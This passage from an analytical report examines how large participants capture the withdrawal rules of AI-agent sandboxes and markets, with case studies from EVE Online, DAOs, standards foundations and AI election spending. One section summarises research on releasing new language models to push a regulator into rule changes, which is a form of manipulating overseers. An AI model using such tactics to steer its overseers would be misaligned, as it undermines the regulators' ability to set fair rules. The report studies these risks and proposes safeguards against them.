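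This was favouritism, but there is no good evidence that the alliance lobbied for it. The developer did not need persuading, because he was a member. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case therefore falls short of capture. It does show that a large participant can also gain influence through an operator's employees, who may hold balances in the market they supervise or have friends who do.

CCP created a unit to investigate its own staff. Another alliance, GoonSwarm, soon made new accusations, and the company announced that players would elect representatives to scrutinise it (Seth Schiesel, *In a Virtual Universe, the Politics Turn Real*, 2007). The accusers could threaten bad publicity and cancelled subscriptions, and the reform was open to all players. Players elected the first nine members of the Council of Stellar Management in 2008. The council meets CCP's staff, who tell it confidentially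 about planned changes, but it can only advise.

At first each account had one vote, and the candidates with the most votes won. Large alliances had an advantage because their leaders could tell thousands of members whom to support, and many players owned several accounts. In 2012 The Mittani, who led GoonSwarm's alliance, received about 10,000 of some 59,000 votes, far more than he needed for a seat.

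CCP changed the system in 2013 to the single transferable vote. Voters rank candidates, and a vote that a candidate does not need, or that goes to a candidate who cannot win, moves to the voter's next choice. With V votes and S seats, the number that guarantees a seat is

Q = V/(S + 1), rounded down, plus 1

With 60,000 votes and 14 seats, the quota Q is 4,001 votes. Suppose three candidates who represent peaceful traders receive 1,500 votes each. Under the old system, all three might lose. Under the new one, if their supporters rank all three, their combined 4,500 votes are enough for one seat. But the new system also helps an alliance that coordinates its votes. If its 10,000 members all vote for one candidate under the old system, the alliance wins one seat. If they all rank the same two candidates in the same order under the new one, the first candidate's surplus votes pass to the second,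 and the alliance wins two seats.

The change protected small groups from wasting their votes but did not remove the advantage of being organised. Alliances published lists telling members how to rank the candidates, and their candidates won most of the seats in many later elections. Turnout also matters, because players outside alliances have little reason to study dozens of candidates. Fewer than one in five eligible accounts voted in 2012.

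It is harder to say what the alliances gained from their seats. CCP could ignore the council, and members from large alliances also asked for things everybody wanted, such as fewer bugs. Early information was one clear benefit. In 2009 a council member resigned after using his knowledge of a coming change to buy goods before their price rose. In a sandbox, a council member who learned that the operator was about to restrict withdrawals could likewise take money out first.

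Such accusations can also be wrong. In 2019 CCP banned Brisc Rubal, a council member who worked as a lobbyist in real life, for allegedly leaking confidential information, but cleared him within weeks.

The council had more visible influence when many players were ready to quit. In June 2011 CCP began to sell expensive virtual clothing, and a leaked company newsletter discussed selling items that might give buyers an advantage. Players protested in the game's main trading hub and cancelled subscriptions. CCP flew the council to Iceland for an emergency meeting, and within months its chief executive had apologised and moved staff back to the core game. Large and small players wanted much the same thing, and the lost subscriptions gave CCP a financial reason to listen. The episode therefore cannot show how the council would behave if the interests of large and small players conflicted.

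### When participants can buy the votes

EVE's players could not legally buy a seat, although extra accounts gave them extra votes. In many blockchain protocols, anyone can buy votes by design, because each governance token carries one vote and tokens are sold on exchanges.

*Dissecting the DAO* (2022), by the analytics firm Chainalysis, studied ten major DAOs and found that less than 1% of the holders of these tokens had 90% of the voting power. Some of the largest addresses belong to exchanges or funds that hold tokens for many people, so ownership may be less concentrated than this figure suggests. Counting the votes actually cast avoids part of this problem. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) found that on Compound, a protocol for lending and borrowing digital currencies, about three voters on average were enough to supply half of the votes on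 a proposal.

Compound had a dispute over such a vote in July 2024. A large holder known as Humpy and an associated group, the Golden Boys, proposed that the protocol hand over 499,000 of its own COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, to a product the group had designed, which they said would earn Compound a return. Voters had rejected similar requests, but this one passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000.

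The margin was about 48,500 tokens, which would have cost about $2.3 million to buy. A buyer could have resold the tokens after the vote. If the price had fallen 10% by then, the buyer would have lost $230,000, about 1% of the sum at stake.

Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, a company that advised Compound on security, had pointed to large token purchases and warned of an attack on the protocol's governance. Humpy's side replied, correctly, that it had followed the rules. The two sides negotiated during the delay that the protocol imposes between a successful vote and its execution. Humpy agreed to cancel the transfer, and in return other participants backed a plan to pay 30% of the protocol's reserves each year to people who locked up their COMP.

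Small holders avoided the risk of losing control of $24 million that belonged to the protocol. Under the plan they could also have received a share of the reserves, though the largest holders would have received the most. Humpy got this offer, which applied to all holders, by first winning a vote for special terms. The vote strengthened Humpy's bargaining position by greatly increasing what Humpy could get without an agreement.

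Participants in Curve, an exchange for digital currencies, openly and routinely pay for votes. Curve issues new CRV tokens to reward people who deposit money in its trading pools. Holders who lock their CRV for up to four years can vote on how to divide these rewards among the pools. A company that issues a digital currency wants rewards for its own pool because they attract deposits and make the currency easier to trade. It can buy and lock CRV itself, but paying other holders for their votes is often cheaper.

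A second protocol, Convex, gathered roughly half of the locked votes and let its own token holders direct them. A marketplace called Votium then let anyone pay those holders to vote for a particular pool. Lloyd, O'Broin and Harrigan (2023) found in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* that these payments largely determined the results of Convex's fortnightly votes. Frax, a company that issues a digital currency, became one of the most important participants although it locked relatively few tokens with Curve directly.

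Buying votes can be very cheap when nobody else is bidding. Suppose 10,000 holders have one vote each, and a proposal would cost them $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. As in Olson's free-rider problem, a single vote almost never changes the result, so a holder who is offered $5 does better to take it. The buyer could get a majority of 5,001 votes for about $25,000.

Many companies compete for the same rewards on Curve, which raises the price of votes. A pool that stands to receive $1 million worth of CRV can afford to pay almost that much for them. Small holders get their share of these payments, whereas small developers got nothing from Project Hug. Pools that cannot pay lose out, and so do CRV holders who do not vote, because the new tokens dilute their holdings.

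Curve has nevertheless set limits. In November 2021 a project called Mochi used a digital currency it had created to acquire a large number of Convex tokens, and directed rewards to its own pool. A small emergency committee cut off the rewards. This protected other participants from a risky currency, but if a handful of people can overrule a purchased vote, a large holder would have a reason to influence them instead.

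### Three routes to the same favour

The table compares what the largest participants did under each kind of operator.

| Case | Who asked, and with what leverage | What they got | Small participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hug | Game developers that might launch elsewhere | Cash and other benefits | Paid the usual fee and had fewer alternatives |
| Spotify and Amazon | Popular services that the platforms needed | Lower commissions | Paid the usual fee without knowing about the exceptions |
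| Coalition for App Fairness | Large developers, through courts and lawmakers | New legal limits, won mainly by Epic | Gained from rules that applied to everyone |
| EVE Online's council | Alliances with thousands of coordinated votes | Seats and early information | Had few seats, but CCP could overrule the council |
| Compound | A holder with enough tokens to win a vote | A $24 million transfer, later cancelled | Narrowly avoided a risk to shared funds |
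| Curve | Companies that paid for votes | A larger share of new tokens | Voters shared the payments, while others bore the dilution |

Company operators gave the clearest examples of selective exemptions, as one would expect where a single executive can sign a contract. The companies could call these exemptions ordinary business with some justification. Google, for example, had never promised to protect small developers from a rival's discount. Apple is better judged by Cook's statement that it treated everyone the same, which is hard to reconcile with the Amazon agreement.

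The three kinds of operator also leave different evidence. Blockchain votes are public, so researchers could study Compound's and Curve's without permission, although they often could not tell who owned an address. EVE's election results are also public, but much of what the council and CCP discuss is confidential. The app store agreements stayed secret for one to four years, and Google tried to keep Spotify's rates secret even during a trial. A count of known cases will therefore overstate corruption in token protocols and understate it in companies.

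A sandbox operator could let deployers elect a council and still sign private contracts with the largest of them. Nothing in EVE's system would have prevented CCP from doing the same. Even if small deployers won every seat, they would have a say over the published withdrawal cap but not over exemptions granted in the private contracts.

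## Do AI companies already organise to shape the rules of agent markets?

AI companies already organise to write the technical standards that agents use and to influence the governments that may regulate them. No public record shows these companies lobbying a sandbox operator about withdrawals, but their conduct elsewhere gives some idea of what the likely large deployers of agents will pay for and where they disagree.

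### Who pays for a seat

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, houses two bodies that matter for agent markets. The Agentic AI Foundation oversees open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data. The x402 Foundation supports the payment protocol x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created and agreed in April 2026 to hand over, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

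Both bodies sell membership in tiers. The terms in the table come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page and from the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which contains the x402 Foundation's charter.

| | Agentic AI Foundation | x402 Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 8 Platinum members at $350,000, with one board seat each | Up to 20 Premier members at $200,000 a year, with one board seat each |
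| Middle tier | Gold members at $200,000, who can nominate candidates for a shared board seat | General members at $25,000–75,000 a year, with one board seat between them |
| Lower tier | Silver members at $5,000–75,000, who can join working groups | None |
| Free tier | Approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies, with no vote | Approved nonprofits, open-source projects and public bodies, with no board seat |

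The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to It's FOSS. A ninth company cannot buy a Platinum place unless the foundation creates more. At list prices, the 18 Gold members at that time would have paid $3.6 million in total, more than the Platinum members' $2.8 million, but they had to share a seat.

The board appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to review proposals for new projects. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The board also set up a working group on agentic commerce. David Nalley of AWS became its chair in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation had 190 members by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, so about 4% of members were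 companies with guaranteed seats.

The x402 Foundation began work in July 2026 with 40 members (Linux Foundation, 2026). The 17 Premier members include AWS, Google, Coinbase, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. If each has filled its seat, they hold 17 of the board's 18 votes. The 18 General members share the remaining vote, but the board chooses who casts it. General members can nominate candidates only if they have made at least three technical contributions in the past six months.

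The board can make decisions with only half of its 18 representatives present, and most decisions need a simple majority, so a meeting of nine could pass a measure with five votes. Amending the charter would require 12 of the 18 to agree and the Linux Foundation to approve.

These fees fit Olson's account of how groups pay for shared benefits. Anyone can use x402 without a protocol fee, so a company that contributes nothing still gains from the foundation's work. A board seat is a selective incentive, because only members who pay for it get one. Google can easily afford the price, but a start-up with ten employees might hesitate to spend $25,000.

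None of this amounts to capture. Standards need funding, and the x402 charter limits funders' influence. It gives the board no power over the protocol's technical direction and forbids it from excluding companies on unreasonable grounds. Neither foundation sets a withdrawal rule. The licence also allows a company that dislikes a change to x402 to copy the code and continue alone, whereas a deployer with $120 million locked in a sandbox could not leave so easily.

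The x402 board can, however, set up conformance programmes, which test whether a product follows the standard. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows why such tests could matter, using a model of a user, the maker of the user's agent, and a platform where the user has an account. If the platform may refuse any agent, users and agent makers invest too little, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a large share of the gains. If users may always send an agent, its maker spends too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on others. Under a third arrangement, the platform's right to refuse an agent depends on a verified test, so it must admit an agent that passes and may refuse one that fails.

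A sandbox operator might likewise use a foundation's test to decide which deployers can withdraw. The companies that wrote the test would then influence the withdrawal rule without approaching the operator. No operator is known to have done this.

### Rival standards and concentrated traffic

OpenAI and Anthropic hold Platinum seats at the Agentic AI Foundation, but neither was on the x402 Foundation's July list of members. Unchained's *x402 Foundation Joins Linux Foundation With Backing From Google, Microsoft and Amazon* reports that both backed a competing standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe created with the investment firm Paradigm. Stripe and Visa support both standards. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) named Microsoft among the companies joining x402 in April, but Microsoft was not on the July list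 either.

A company that joins both camps has a say in whichever standard wins. Competition between the standards also protects companies that have no say, because they can switch if one standard starts to favour its board members. They would lose this protection if one standard replaced the other.

A few parties account for most of the payments on x402. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator, or payment go-between, handled 63.54% of payments on Base and another handled 67.72% on Solana. They also found Gini coefficients above 0.98 for payers and recipients on both blockchains, on a scale from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one party has everything).

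Payments are more concentrated than the number of wallets suggests. On Base, the 112 busiest paying wallets made just over half of the payments. When Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that shared a source of funds, they found that three parties made over half. One of them, t54, accounted for 21.74% of payments, and a company called t54 labs is a General member of the x402 Foundation.

These parties may not have much at stake, since most of the payments circulate among linked wallets. The largest of them, lnpay, sent 31.6 million payments from its own fleet of wallets to its own hub, and 98% of the money then went back to the wallet that had funded the fleet. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since May 2025 at about $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions, an average of 14 cents each. These sums are too small to justify hiring a lobbyist. The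 facilitators' shares of traffic matter more, because a company that carries two-thirds of it could start charging for it or refuse some customers, which would give the company some of an operator's power over deployers.

### The industry's money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have spent far more on American elections than on standards. Much of the money went to super PACs, campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). The industry's super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who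 pushed for them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

A second network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, the group behind the network.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. These figures come from Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for Congress and lost in June. His defeat was probably the industry's best result of the year, although many things besides advertising affect a primary. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the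 issue of AI."

Leading the Future then became cautious about spending. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, while its network reported $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Hashim and Irwin add that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter.

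In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. These super PACs won the races that were never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Shakeel Hashim of the AI policy newsletter Transformer judged that industry groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), he wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

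The midterm results don't show that concentrated money fails when the public is watching, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and a group that backed Republicans in close races would have done badly whatever its views on AI. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives voters' opposition to data centers a larger role in key races, while Hashim thought AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

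The ballot measures are better evidence. According to Hashim, voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centers. Stigler thought the oil industry would have lost a direct vote on a single policy, and the AI industry lost votes that were close to that kind. People outside a sandbox would have no direct vote on its withdrawal cap.

Campaign money can also frighten lawmakers out of introducing bills, and bills that were never introduced cannot be counted. But this fear cannot have been very widespread, because Democrats put forward a wide range of AI proposals in the weeks before the election (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

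Leading the Future looks much like Olson's privileged group, since a few rich donors paid for a campaign that would have helped the whole industry. Its lack of new donations could mean that others were content to let them pay, or that they had lost faith in the campaign. Olson's theory fits the other side less well. He expected large, scattered groups, like the people who might suffer from weak AI rules, to stay silent, but well-funded organisations campaigned for them, partly because a large AI company provided some of the money. If large deployers disagreed about a withdrawal rule, one of them might similarly fund the small participants' campaign.

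### A bill that one company drafted

In September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower AI development and urgent federal legislation, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford recount in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026). Stigler's theory gives a reason for suspicion, because established companies can use regulation to keep out new ones. The leaders may also have meant what they said. In one poll, 60% of the electorate believed AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. A public appeal contains too little detail to show which explanation is better.

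On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the bill, companies that evaluate AI models for safety would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

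Anthropic, which funded the pro-regulation side in the elections, had thus drafted a bill that safety advocates found too weak. This does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress had not passed the bill and a law weaker than a rival proposal may still be stricter than no federal law. It does show how much a company can gain by writing the first draft, since everyone else then argues about its wording. Anthropic promised changes only after outsiders had read the text. A deployer could likewise give a sandbox operator a draft withdrawal rule in private.

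AI companies do not fit well with Stigler's usual description of an industry as a single buyer of favourable rules. Anthropic funded one side in the elections and OpenAI's president funded the other, but the two companies sat on the same standards board and backed the same payment protocol. This pattern makes more sense when each issue is considered separately. A common standard helps every company whose agents use it, while state safety laws affect companies differently, depending on what they already do and what they expect to build. The split between the two companies may also be narrower than it appears from the campaign money, because an executive's donation is not company policy.

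Large deployers would probably divide in the same way and unite only on rules that help them all, such as a lower exit fee. The evidence for this comes from politics and standard-setting, where the companies deal with lawmakers or with each other. It is weak evidence of how an operator that depends on their business would respond.

### Changing a rule by releasing a model

AI developers may be able to influence rules by releasing new models, which ordinary lobbyists cannot do. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that making a new model available to people who use AI agents to bargain for them may lead a regulator to change its rules, even if nobody ends up using the model.

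The model has two traders, Alice and Bob, and a regulator. Each trader picks an AI model as a delegate, and the regulator picks the rules under which the delegates deal with each other. These rules can determine, for example, whether each side knows the other's private information, whether the delegates may exchange messages, and how many rounds they have. The regulator wants either the fairest or the most efficient result. It works out which delegates Alice and Bob would choose under each set of rules, then adopts the rules that lead to the best outcome.

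The payoffs came from GLEE, a collection of 80,100 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained over a sum of money, negotiated the price of an item, or tried to persuade a buyer. The team had not collected the games to test this idea.

In the main example, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money. If Alice's share is p, the regulator scores fairness as

1 − 4(p − 0.5)²

An equal split scores 1, and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. Four models are available at first. Alice then releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bob can also use.

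| | Alice's delegate | Bob's delegate | Alice gets | Bob gets | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, neither side knew how patient the other was. If the regulator kept those rules, Alice would use the new model and fairness would fall, so the regulator switches to rules under which each side knows the other's patience. Neither trader then uses the new model, but Alice is better off than before its release and Bob is worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. The new model works like a credible threat to leave, which can also win a concession without being carried out.

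To see how common the effect was, the researchers took every set of two to twelve of the 13 models and added each missing model in turn, counting each addition as a release. This gave 53,079 releases for each type of game and each of the regulator's two goals. After 43–53% of the releases, the regulator's earlier rules were no longer the best. Many releases helped one trader and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

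Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made this effect more common, even though a regulator might use bans to prevent it. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. In persuasion games with one that wanted efficiency, it rose from 18.3% to 35.7%. With five models and eight possible sets of rules, a regulator that cannot ban anything has eight options, while one that can ban a single model has 48. The more options the regulator has, the more often its best choice changes after a release. The rate generally fell once the regulator could ban many models, because it could then remove the new one along with others.

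The regulator in this study is more like a sandbox operator than a legislature, since it sets the terms of trade directly and can revise them at once. Suppose an operator makes every deployer wait one day to withdraw money. A large deployer that also develops AI releases an agent that could exploit pricing errors and take the money out within that day, so the operator begins requiring approval for each withdrawal. The large deployer gets approval quickly because it has years of clean trades, while small deployers wait weeks. The large deployer has gained an advantage over them without using the new agent or asking the operator for anything.

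This would not be capture in the usual sense, because the operator would still be pursuing its original goal, perhaps as well as it could. In the bargaining example, Bob would have received even less if the regulator had kept the old rules. But a record of the operator's meetings would not show what had happened, and a ban on lobbying would not prevent it.

The simulations show that the effect can arise with real language models, but not that it has arisen in a real market. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they left out regulators with incomplete information and markets with many traders. Their regulator also changes the rules for very small gains, such as the 0.014 improvement in fairness in the example. A real operator might accept a slightly worse result to avoid rewriting its rules. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were old by the time the paper appeared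 in August 2026, and newer ones may bargain differently. The study also tried every release mechanically, so it cannot show whether a developer would foresee the regulator's response well enough to release a model in order to provoke it.

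## Which safeguards make withdrawal rules harder to capture?

A large deployer can seek a private exemption, threaten to take its business elsewhere, buy votes, or press for repeated small increases in the cap. Each safeguard blocks only some of these tactics. No large agent economy is known to have tried any of the safeguards on its withdrawal rule, so the evidence comes from app stores, financial regulation and blockchain protocols, and from two designs researchers proposed in 2026.

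### Fewer private decisions

An operator could commit in its charter to offer every deployer the same withdrawal terms. This would block private deals like the one Google made with Spotify and weaken threats to leave. In the earlier example, a higher exit fee raised $50 million, and the operator stood to lose $18 million if a large mobile deployer left. It could keep that deployer by granting an exemption that cost $6 million. If it had to offer everyone the same terms, it could satisfy the deployer only by giving up the whole $50 million, so it would refuse. Three such deployers would have to threaten to leave together, and they would then face the free-rider problem that private deals let them avoid.

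If the three succeeded, small participants would pay the lower fee too. But people outside the sandbox might be worse off than after a single exemption, because everyone could take money out more cheaply.

A ban fails if the operator can reward a deployer in another way. A rule about commissions alone would have missed Google's payments under Project Hug. An operator can also write a general rule whose conditions only one deployer meets, such as faster withdrawals for anyone who has held $100 million for three years. The charter would have to cover side payments, and an auditor would have to see the contracts, because Apple's special terms for Amazon showed that a promise is not enough.

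Publishing contacts between the operator and deployers would make secret deals harder to arrange. A list of meetings, like the SEC's on money market funds, cannot show whether the talks changed anything, so publishing the documents that deployers give the operator would reveal more. Anthropic did not promise to rewrite part of its draft AI bill until outsiders had read it. Similarly, an outsider who could read a deployer's fraud records might notice that a month was missing. Neither kind of record would reveal a deployer's influence when the operator anticipates what the deployer wants.

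### Rules that change by formula or after a delay

A rule that adjusts automatically to a published measure gives deployers fewer occasions to lobby. For example, an operator could limit total monthly withdrawals to 10% of its reserves:

W = 0.1·R

A rule could limit participants' total monthly withdrawals to 10% of reserves. With reserves of $200 million, they could withdraw $20 million a month. If reserves fell to $150 million, the limit would fall to $15 million without anyone having to meet to change it. Setting the limit by formula would make it harder for deployers to win a long series of small increases, each of which strengthens their position for the next.

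Deployers would instead lobby over the formula and who certifies the reserves. They might also manipulate the reserve figure. A deployer that deposited $50 million the day before the count would raise that month's limit by $5 million, and could then withdraw the extra amount itself. If the operator averaged reserves over 30 days, the same one-day deposit would raise the limit by only about $170,000.

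Sudden thresholds are more dangerous than gradual changes, as the 30% trigger for money market gates showed in 2020. Under the 10% formula, a $1 million fall in reserves lowers the withdrawal limit by only $100,000, so there is no single cutoff that deployers would rush to withdraw before. Deployers who expected reserves to keep falling would still want to withdraw early.

Deployers could also exploit an automatic procedure by releasing a new AI model, as in the Poisoned Apple effect that Shapira and colleagues found. A procedure that adjusts one number to follow a slow-moving measure is probably safer than one that chooses among whole sets of rules, as the regulator in their simulation did.

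A waiting period before a decision takes effect gives people who would lose from it time to find out and object. In the Compound dispute, the two sides used such a delay to negotiate the cancellation of a $24 million transfer. Ninety days' notice of a higher cap could help small participants in the same way, if someone read the notice and told them.

Advance notice of a stricter cap on withdrawals would do harm, because deployers' agents would read it within seconds and withdraw under the old rule. Delaying when a change takes effect therefore suits decisions that loosen a rule better than those that tighten it.

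### Who pays the people who decide?

A deployer's threat to leave works because the operator needs the fees. If the people who set the withdrawal rule had a fixed budget from an endowment or a flat charge on every account, a large deployer's departure would cost them little. The drawback is that an operator with guaranteed funding has less reason to care when customers leave over bad service, as Hirschman saw in Nigeria's state railways.

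One safeguard is to fund the operator through fees but have a separate board decide on withdrawals. Its members could serve fixed terms, own nothing inside the sandbox, and agree not to work for a deployer for some years after leaving. The board would still depend on the operator for data, and deployers could still lobby it, as fund companies lobbied the SEC over the holdback. It might also be too strict, since people would blame it for a crisis but give it no credit for trade.

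Neither arrangement gives a voice to people who cannot afford a lobbyist. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite addressed this problem in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They argued that a regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, but that the same familiarity makes capture easier. Their remedy, which they called tripartism, brings in a public interest group as a third party with three powers:

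- It can see all the information that the regulator has.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can take the company to court under the same law as the regulator, if the regulator fails to act.

In a sandbox, a paid advocate could hold these powers on behalf of small participants and outsiders. A yearly charge of 0.4% on the $1 billion in the earlier example would raise $4 million, enough to match the deployers' campaign. A small participant would pay $16, and the five large deployers would together pay $2.4 million. Olson expected large groups to stay silent because each member would leave the cost to others, which a compulsory charge would prevent.

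Deployers might then try to capture the advocate. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the role, so that a more determined group could replace one that had grown too friendly with those it was meant to check. This works only if somebody notices that the advocate has grown too friendly. The people an advocate represents may also disagree, since a looser rule gives each small participant a visible gain of $200 and a less visible risk, while outsiders only lose. A sandbox might therefore need two advocates, one for small participants and one for outsiders, with a public authority appointing the second.

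Speaking up alone may not be enough, since the campaigners for stricter money market rules did not get capital requirements. But they had no seat at the negotiations and no enforcement power, so their defeat is only weak evidence of how an advocate with Ayres and Braithwaite's three powers would do.

### Leaving as a veto

Some blockchain protocols protect a minority by letting it leave before a decision takes effect. MolochDAO, an organisation that pools money for public goods, made this "rage quit" well known. As Gitcoin describes it, members contribute money to a shared treasury and receive voting shares. After a vote closes, members who disagree have a grace period in which they can leave with their portion of the treasury, and the majority cannot spend that portion in the meantime. In one organisation built on Moloch's code, which Consensys (2020) audited, the vote and the grace period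 each lasted seven days.

In a hypothetical treasury of $1 million with 100 shares, each share is worth $10,000. A majority votes to spend $400,000 on a project. A member who holds ten shares and thinks the project is worthless would expect their stake to fall from $100,000 to $60,000, but they can leave during the grace period with the full $100,000. Members who stay then bear more of the cost, so the majority has a reason to avoid proposals that many members hate.

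The same arithmetic can lead to a run, as when a member who has not voted thinks the project is worth $5,000 per share. If everyone stays, each share is worth $11,000 to that member, $6,000 in cash plus $5,000 from the project, which is more than the $10,000 from leaving. If half the members leave, the treasury has $500,000, spends $400,000 on the project, and has only $2,000 left for each remaining share. Staying is then worth only $7,000 per share, so the member should leave too, even though the treasury never owed anyone more than it had.

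The timing of withdrawal affects how members vote. In The DAO, an earlier investment fund, members who had voted on a proposal could not leave until the result was known. Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016) pointed out that an opponent could either leave at once without risk or vote no and be stuck if the proposal passed. Supporters ran no such risk, so the votes would lean towards yes. Moloch's grace period comes after the vote, so members can vote against a proposal and leave only if it passes.

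### Lido's two sets of holders

Lido applies the idea to a much larger system. It lets people stake ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, by locking it up to help secure the network in return for rewards. Users receive a token called stETH that represents their ether. But only holders of another token, LDO, can vote on Lido's rules, and they can approve a change that harms stETH holders.

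Lido first considered a remedy in 2022 and put it into effect on 4 July 2025, according to Lido's *Dual Governance*. The vote to enable it was nearly unanimous. Lido managed over a quarter of all staked ether at the time (The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*). Holders of stETH who object to a decision can lock their tokens in a special account. The table shows what happens next, based on Lido's overview and its *Guide to Dual Governance*.

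| State | What starts it | What happens to LDO holders' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Objectors have locked less than 1% of all stETH | They take effect after three days |
| Veto signalling | Locked tokens reach 1% | They wait 5 to 45 days, and longer when more people object |
| Rage quit | Locked tokens reach 10% and the signalling period ends | They wait until all the locked tokens have left Lido |
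| Cooldown | A veto or rage quit ends | They can take effect even if more than 1% still object |

If LDO holders cancel the proposal during veto signalling, objectors can take their tokens back and stay. If LDO holders refuse and a rage quit begins, nobody can take locked tokens back or stop the exit. Objectors' ether then stays locked for another 60 to 180 days in an account that LDO holders cannot control. Objectors who would accept these terms are unlikely to be bluffing, and a research note on the system's settings, also called *Dual Governance*, lists a credible way to signal a commitment to leave among its aims.

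Lido's overview describes how a veto would work but gives no real example. The known record consists of software faults and repairs. *The Double-Edged DAO Sword* reports that Certora's auditors found a way for objectors to block Lido's decisions forever. A tiebreaker committee could act after a year of continuous rage quit, but objectors could prevent this by letting the system return to normal for an instant once a year and then vetoing again. Lido fixed this by adding a cooldown after successful vetoes.

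Another flaw was reported within weeks of the launch. *DG weakness reported through Immunefi*, a notice on Lido's forum, says it affected a step that extends a rage quit and should run only once. Lido's *Security Disclosures* dates the report to 21 July 2025 and rates it moderate. No funds were at risk. The fix needed its own vote, and nikita.p (2025) announced on the forum that it was live on 12 September, 53 days after the listed date.

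A small number of people can also switch the veto off. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* describes two committees of seven. Four members of one can declare an emergency, and five members of the other can then return all power to LDO voters. This is meant for dealing with a serious software flaw, but someone trying to defeat the veto would need to win over nine people at most. Lido intended the arrangement to be temporary and set it to expire on 20 June 2026, but the proposal was to keep it for another year.

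### Why an exit veto could harm a sandbox

Lido's veto protects small holders because all stETH holders have much the same interest. If a large holder objects to a bad change and delays it, small holders benefit without doing anything. The main danger for small holders is being trapped under a harmful rule, which they can avoid by leaving.

A sandbox's large deployers often want different things from everyone else. In a sandbox holding $1 billion, Lido's thresholds of 1% and 10% would be $10 million and $100 million. A single deployer with $120 million could pass both, while small participants with $4,000 each would need 2,500 people to reach the first and 25,000 to reach the second. Outsiders would have no funds there to lock. A veto meant to protect small participants would therefore let each of the five largest deployers stop any decision, including a stricter withdrawal cap.

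Containment rules exist to control withdrawals, including those by deployers who object to a rule change. Suppose the operator proposes a stricter cap because its reserves are falling, and deployers with $100 million lock their balances in protest. If the current limit allows withdrawals of $20 million a month, the stricter cap has to wait at least five months for them to leave. If the operator lifts the limit so that they can leave quickly, $100 million reaches outside markets at once.

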